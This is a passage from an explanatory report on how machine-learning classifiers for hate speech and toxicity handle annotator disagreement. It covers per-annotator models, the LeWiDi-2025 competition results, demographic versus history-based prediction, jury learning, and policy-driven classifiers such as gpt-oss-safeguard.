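A soft label records how many people said yes but not which ones, which can make the labels inconsistent. If two posts contain the same insult, but the first happens to go to annotators who find it hateful and the second to annotators who don't, the majority labels will contradict each other even though every annotator was consistent.

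*Dealing with Disagreements* presents a model that avoids this by learning each annotator's answers separately. A shared language model, BERT, turns a post into a list of numbers, and each annotator has a small output layer that predicts their answer from those numbers. During training, the loss for a post is the sum of the errors for the annotators who labelled it. After training, the model predicts an answer for every annotator, including those who never saw the post, and the developer can take a majority vote or use the predictions in some other way.

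The researchers tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech. Even when the goal was to predict the majority label, the new model did slightly better than an ordinary model trained on majority labels (F1 scores of 59.5 and 57.3). It wrongly labelled fewer posts as hateful but found only 60% of the posts that the majority had called hateful, compared with 69% for the ordinary model. A platform that mainly wants to avoid missing hate speech might therefore prefer the ordinary model.

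Training took 22.3 minutes, only slightly longer than the 20.5 for the ordinary model and much less than the 158.4 for 18 separate models. The separate models also did worst, with an F1 score of 53.5, presumably because each could learn from only one person's labels.

The individual predictions can also help a platform decide which posts to send to a human moderator. The researchers measured how much the 18 predictions for each post varied, on a scale from 0 to 0.25. The average was 0.17 when the model got the majority label wrong and 0.05 when the model got it right. Some errors came with near-unanimous predictions, so sending moderators only the posts with varied predictions would miss those errors.

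The method needs many labels from each person. On an emotion dataset with 82 annotators, it beat the ordinary model for only two of six emotions. After the researchers removed the 29 people with the fewest labels, it did better for four, though the score ranges still largely overlapped. But removing a third of the annotators also discards their perspectives, which the method is meant to preserve. The method may also be hard to use on many platforms, where people label only a few dozen items each.

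One solution is to group annotators who tend to agree and train one output per group. According to *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), this predicted labels better than majority voting or modelling every annotator individually, and required less computing. But an annotator whose views match no group may end up in the nearest one, where the others outvote them again.

### Predicting what individuals will say

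The most recent large comparison of such methods is the 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes its two tasks, which were to predict the share of annotators who chose each label and to predict each annotator's own answer. Fifteen teams submitted results. The table compares the lowest error on the second task with the error from always predicting the most common answer. For sarcasm and paraphrases, which annotators rated on scales, the error is the average distance between predicted and actual ratings, as a percentage of the scale.

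| Dataset | Number of annotators | Lowest error | Error of the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 872 | 15.6% | 23.9% |
| Irony in nine languages | 506 | 28.9% | 31.6% |
| Paraphrases | 4 | 8.0% | 36.2% |
| Natural language inference | 4 | 12.4% | 34.5% |

Models learned a lot about the annotators in the two datasets where four people had each labelled hundreds of items, but very little about the 506 people who judged irony. Only one team did significantly better than a simple baseline on the irony dataset. The annotators in the two four-person datasets had also written down their reasons, and the best systems used these explanations, so the results may not carry over to projects that record only labels.

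The three best systems overall predicted each annotator's answer first and calculated the shares from those answers, which suggests that knowing who disagrees helps even when the developer only wants to know how many people do. But all the annotators in the test also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't measure how well the systems would predict a new person's views.

The competition's scoring for yes-or-no questions also has a weakness when few people label each item. The score was the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and recorded shares of each answer. Suppose 10% of the population would call a reply ironic, and five random people label it. Usually, at most one of them will say yes. A model that predicts the true 10% will have an average distance of 0.24, while a model that predicts 0% will have 0.20, so the model that ignores the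 minority gets the better score. Leonardelli and colleagues chose this measure because earlier research had found other problems with cross-entropy, and they say evaluation needs more thought.

The winning system, Opt-ICL, filled a language model's prompt with as many of an annotator's earlier answers as possible. These examples greatly improved its predictions, while information such as age and gender made almost no difference. Some smaller models in the competition did benefit from demographic details, especially nationality and ethnicity.

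*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. Training language models on annotators' gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve predictions of how individuals would rate a text, but training on each annotator's earlier ratings improved them by a fairly wide margin. A developer therefore can't find out what Black women think of a post by telling a model to answer as a Black woman.

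Demographics can still matter for particular posts. *Who and What?* looked for traits that predict ratings in four collections of offensive or hateful comments. In two of them, no trait predicted ratings on its own, but some combinations of trait and text did. For example, older annotators' ratings depended more on whether a comment contained hateful words, and there were signs that women rated comments with slurs about prostitution as more toxic. The statistical method is designed to ignore small or uncertain effects, so it may have missed minor effects of other traits.

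These patterns were not very stable. When the researchers split one dataset's annotators into two groups with similar backgrounds, only about half of the effects appeared in both. In another dataset, the two traits that consistently predicted ratings were whether annotators were fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed, both of which are close to the rating itself. The researchers suggest spending more of the budget where background is likely to matter, for instance by having many women label comments with slurs against women.

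### Choosing whose judgement counts

Even when developers preserve disagreement in the data, a platform still has to decide whether to delete a post that a model predicts 40% of people will find hateful. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Jury Learning* that no classifier can satisfy everyone, so developers should choose openly whose judgement it follows. They cite an earlier result in which a toxicity classifier's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, when the test took account of people outside the majority.

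In one system, the developer describes a jury, for example 12 people of whom six are women and three are Black. The software randomly picks annotators from the dataset who fit the description and predicts how each would rate a post. It averages the 12 ratings, repeats the process with other annotators who fit, and takes the median of the averages. The developer can also see how individual jurors would vote and the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the result. The developer can vary the jury by topic, for example by giving religious groups more seats when a post is about religion.

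Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to put together juries for judging toxic comments. The share of non-white people on these juries was 2.9 times that among the original dataset's annotators, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as large. These juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments.

The 14% shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new verdicts are better. Each juror's rating is also a prediction, which missed the real annotator's rating by an average of 0.62 points on a five-point scale. A standard classifier, which predicts the same rating for everyone, missed by 1.05. If a dataset includes only three non-binary people, giving that group more seats means reusing predictions for the same three people.

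The software predicts each juror's rating individually and doesn't assume that all women or all Black people agree, so the weak results for demographic prediction are less of a problem here than they may seem. Still, those results mean that a jury that looks balanced may not include the views a developer hopes to represent. Choosing jurors by how they voted on a few test posts would be more direct, though it would also make it easier to pick a jury that gives the desired answer. Gordon and colleagues say their method represents progress "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor", but the software can't guarantee that its users have good intentions.

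### Leaving the rule open until use

A developer can also wait to define a category until it is time to classify content. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of language models with downloadable weights that classify text according to a policy the developer supplies. Each model takes the policy and a post as input, reasons about how the rules apply, and returns a classification. The developer can change the definition by editing the policy, whereas an ordinary classifier learns the rule implicitly from its training labels, so a new definition usually requires new labels and more training.

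Changing one sentence about unnamed groups could reverse the verdict on the street post. Two communities with different rules can use the same model.

OpenAI said at the release that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate, and that the models can be slow and expensive to run on large amounts of content. The developer also needs people to label some posts under each policy to check whether the model applies the rules correctly. This is much cheaper than labelling a whole training set, but the developer has to repeat it whenever the policy changes substantially.

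A written policy still has to be interpreted. If it bans "demeaning" language without defining the term, the model applies a meaning it learned in training, and users can't see whose meaning that is. Small choices in the policy and the prompt probably matter too, as they did for the other models that Wessel and colleagues and Reiter and colleagues tested. A developer could run the model with several reasonable versions of the policy and send the posts that get different labels to a person.

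If the original posts still exist, a labeling policy can add a category that annotators were never offered. For example, a model could relabel old posts to separate prejudiced remarks from hate speech. The new labels would show how the model applies that distinction, but someone would have to ask the original annotators to learn how they would have applied it.
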